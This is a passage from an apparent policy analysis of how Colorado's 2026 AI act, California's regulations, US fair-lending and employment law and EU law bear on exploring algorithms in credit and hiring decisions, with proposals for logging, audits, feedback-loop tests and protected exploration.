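Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law before it took effect. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new act drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The remaining duties mostly concern notice, records and review. From 1 January 2027, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires lenders and employers whose software materially influences a decision to tell people so. After a refusal, they have 30 days to describe in plain language the decision and the software's part in it. If a lottery affected the result, an honest description would presumably have to mention it.

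Applicants may also ask for human review, as far as is commercially reasonable, by someone who does not simply defer to the software. In an exploring system, each time a reviewer reverses a refusal, the applicant's real chance of approval differs from the recorded one. The firm must therefore log reversals, or its later audits will use the wrong weights.

The act gives people a right to correct false personal data, but not predictions or scores. If a system underrates an applicant because it has never approved anyone similar, this right does little to help, since every fact in the file may be accurate.

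Software developers must tell customers about updates, including changes to a model's parameters, that are likely to materially affect its results. A system that updates after every batch of decisions could drift a long way without any single update being large enough to report.

The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by the same date. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026) that firms have too little time and that the state has published no estimate of their costs. EPIC, a privacy organisation, has asked for stronger rules. Its *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* also criticises the act because many industries are exempt and only the attorney general can enforce it. A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could still delay the act's start, as Davis Wright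 Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May.

California's new privacy regulations start on the same day as Colorado's act. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two. California's regulations apply only to firms that are larger or handle a lot of personal data, and only where software decides without real human involvement. A screener that ranks résumés for a recruiter who reads them would fall under Colorado's act but not California's regulations. Where California's regulations do apply, people can find out how the firm will use the software's output in future decisions, which is the closest either state comes to addressing how the software learns.

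The firm must also offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human. If members of one group opt out more often, the system will learn less about that group. A hiring tool is exempt from this requirement if it is used only to assess people's ability to do the job and does so without unlawful discrimination. A UCB screener may not qualify for the exemption, because part of its score measures how much the employer would learn from an interview.

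Separate employment regulations, in force since October 2025, require Californian employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years.

### Objections to random decisions

The randomness that Lee and colleagues question on ethical grounds also creates legal risks. American regulators have traditionally checked which details go into a model. They learn less from that check when the rule is random, because applicants with identical details can get different decisions. Under European law, a claimant looks for a comparable person whom the firm treated better without justification, and random decisions produce many such pairs. Better average outcomes for the group later on may not be a defence against a claim about one decision made while the system was still learning.

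Giving identical applicants the same chance solves part of the legal problem, because the draw then does not depend on race or sex. Proving that the chances were equal is harder. If a woman is refused a loan and finds that a man with an identical application received one, she has the beginnings of a case, and the lender can rebut it only with a record of both probabilities and of the draw. An employer that explores without keeping such records creates evidence against itself that it cannot rebut.

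This answer does not cover every law, since a statute could require consistency for its own sake. Lee and colleagues consider the legal status of such systems in credit and insurance unclear, and they do not present their own proposal as legally compliant.

### Using group membership to direct exploration

An algorithm learns fastest about a neglected group if it can use group membership as an input, which American law mostly prohibits. Regulation B lets a scoring system use age under certain conditions, but no other protected characteristic. Title VII forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment-related tests by race or sex. It is debatable whether a résumé model counts as such a test, but the UCB bonus in Li and colleagues' study depended partly on both race and sex. The Black and Hispanic share of interviews was smaller without these inputs, which gives some idea of how compliance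 might affect those applicants.

European law is slightly more permissive. The EU's Court of Justice has let employers prefer equally qualified women where women are under-represented, as long as the preference is not automatic. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act also extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). That should help auditors, but the law treats detecting bias separately from choosing applicants by ethnicity.

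Special purpose credit programmes let American lenders lend to disadvantaged groups that their normal standards exclude. Since July 2026, for-profit lenders can no longer define those groups by race, colour, national origin or sex. The CFPB has also withdrawn its 2020 guidance on the programmes (Law360, *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*). The regulation still gives credit inexperience as an example of a need that a programme can address. It requires a written plan with evidence of the need and either an end date or a review date. A lender could run a trial for people with thin credit files on those terms.

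Exploring by uncertainty uses no group labels, and Lee and colleagues call it "meaningfully different from affirmative action". An opponent could argue that uncertainty is a proxy for race. Under the new Regulation B, whether that argument succeeds depends on intent, which includes intent to advantage people as well as to disadvantage them. A lender that adopts the method to improve its predictions is in a stronger legal position than one whose internal memos describe it as a way to approve more Black applicants, even if both run the same code.

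### What regulators could ask for

**Logging.** Every other measure depends on logs, though logs alone do not stop a group from being excluded. Colorado's act mentions version numbers and changelogs, and requires firms to keep their records for three years, but neither it nor Regulation B requires firms to record choice probabilities. The AI Act requires employers to keep logs for at least six months, which may be too short to see how a new employee performs, and Regulation B's 25-month retention period ends before many car loans do. Recording the choice probability adds one number per decision and costs almost nothing. Firms are more likely to worry about data privacy and about giving evidence to plaintiffs.

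Repeated audits catch a system that becomes biased after passing its first test. New York already requires an annual audit, and a regulator could ask for it to include monthly figures at little extra cost. Checking the people a firm refused is much more expensive because it takes exploratory loans or interviews, and small groups need the most of these. Business groups resist new audit duties, and the end of the effects test removes one of the main reasons lenders had to pay for audits voluntarily. BLDS and SolasAI have a legal argument for reversing that change, but also a commercial interest in doing so.

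**A duty to test for feedback loops** is the only option on the list aimed directly at both the tilt towards steady rewards and perpetual underestimation. EU law already outlines such a duty. A replay test with two identical groups would make Article 15's requirement measurable, and a thousand simulated runs would cost far less than a single field trial. Regulators should apply the test to periodic retraining too. The main expense is expert time. A firm could still make its system look good by choosing favourable assumptions about the people it has never approved, which is the test's main weakness, though publishing the assumptions would help.

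**Protected room for exploration.** Only new outcomes can correct a rating that no existing data contradict, so this option addresses the cause of the selective-labels problem. Kilbertus supports some randomness in approvals, and some industry commenters on Regulation B asked the CFPB for safe harbours, though not for this purpose. A regulator could protect lenders that keep exploration below a set rate, use the same probabilities for everyone in a band, refuse clearly unaffordable cases and record every random draw. In the audit example, with a gain of 100 dollars on each repaid loan and a loss of 900 on each default, the lender would lose 6,000 dollars on the 30 exploratory loans, or 200 per loan. It would lose about 64,000 on the 320 loans needed for a precise estimate. Default also harms borrowers, so consumer groups would have reason to insist on small loans and a high floor. A lender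 protected by one agency would still be exposed to other laws. The AI Act's regulatory sandboxes, for instance, shield participants who follow official guidance in good faith from fines, but not from claims for damages.

**Shared data on rejected applicants.** Some people refused by one lender borrow from another, and their repayments can fill gaps in the first lender's data without anyone making an extra loan. Regulation B already allows scoring systems built on several lenders' data, though each lender must validate the system on its own results once it has them. Upstart adds outside loans to its training data. But the people who find credit elsewhere are usually the safer ones. If 200 of the 600 refused applicants in the audit example borrow from a competitor and 170 of them repay, the shared data show a repayment rate of 85 percent, while the true rate for all 600 is 70 percent. People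 whom every lender refuses are missing from the repayment data, and one lender's mistake can spread to the others through a common dataset. A separate CFPB rule will require lenders to collect data on small-business applications from January 2028. Those records will show who applied and who was refused, but not who would have repaid.

**Temporary hiring interventions.** Subsidies and interview requirements address perpetual underestimation. Judging by the models, they work best when they end after employers have learned enough. Komiyama and Noda support such temporary measures, while Baek and Makhdoumi favour a short, large programme over a long, mild one. In the United States, a programme that reserves interviews by race would face a Title VII challenge and an administration that opposes such preferences. A regulator could instead subsidise interviews for people with unusual qualifications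 or career paths. That is easier to defend, but it reaches fewer members of the neglected group for the same money and does nothing about interviewers who rate that group unfairly.
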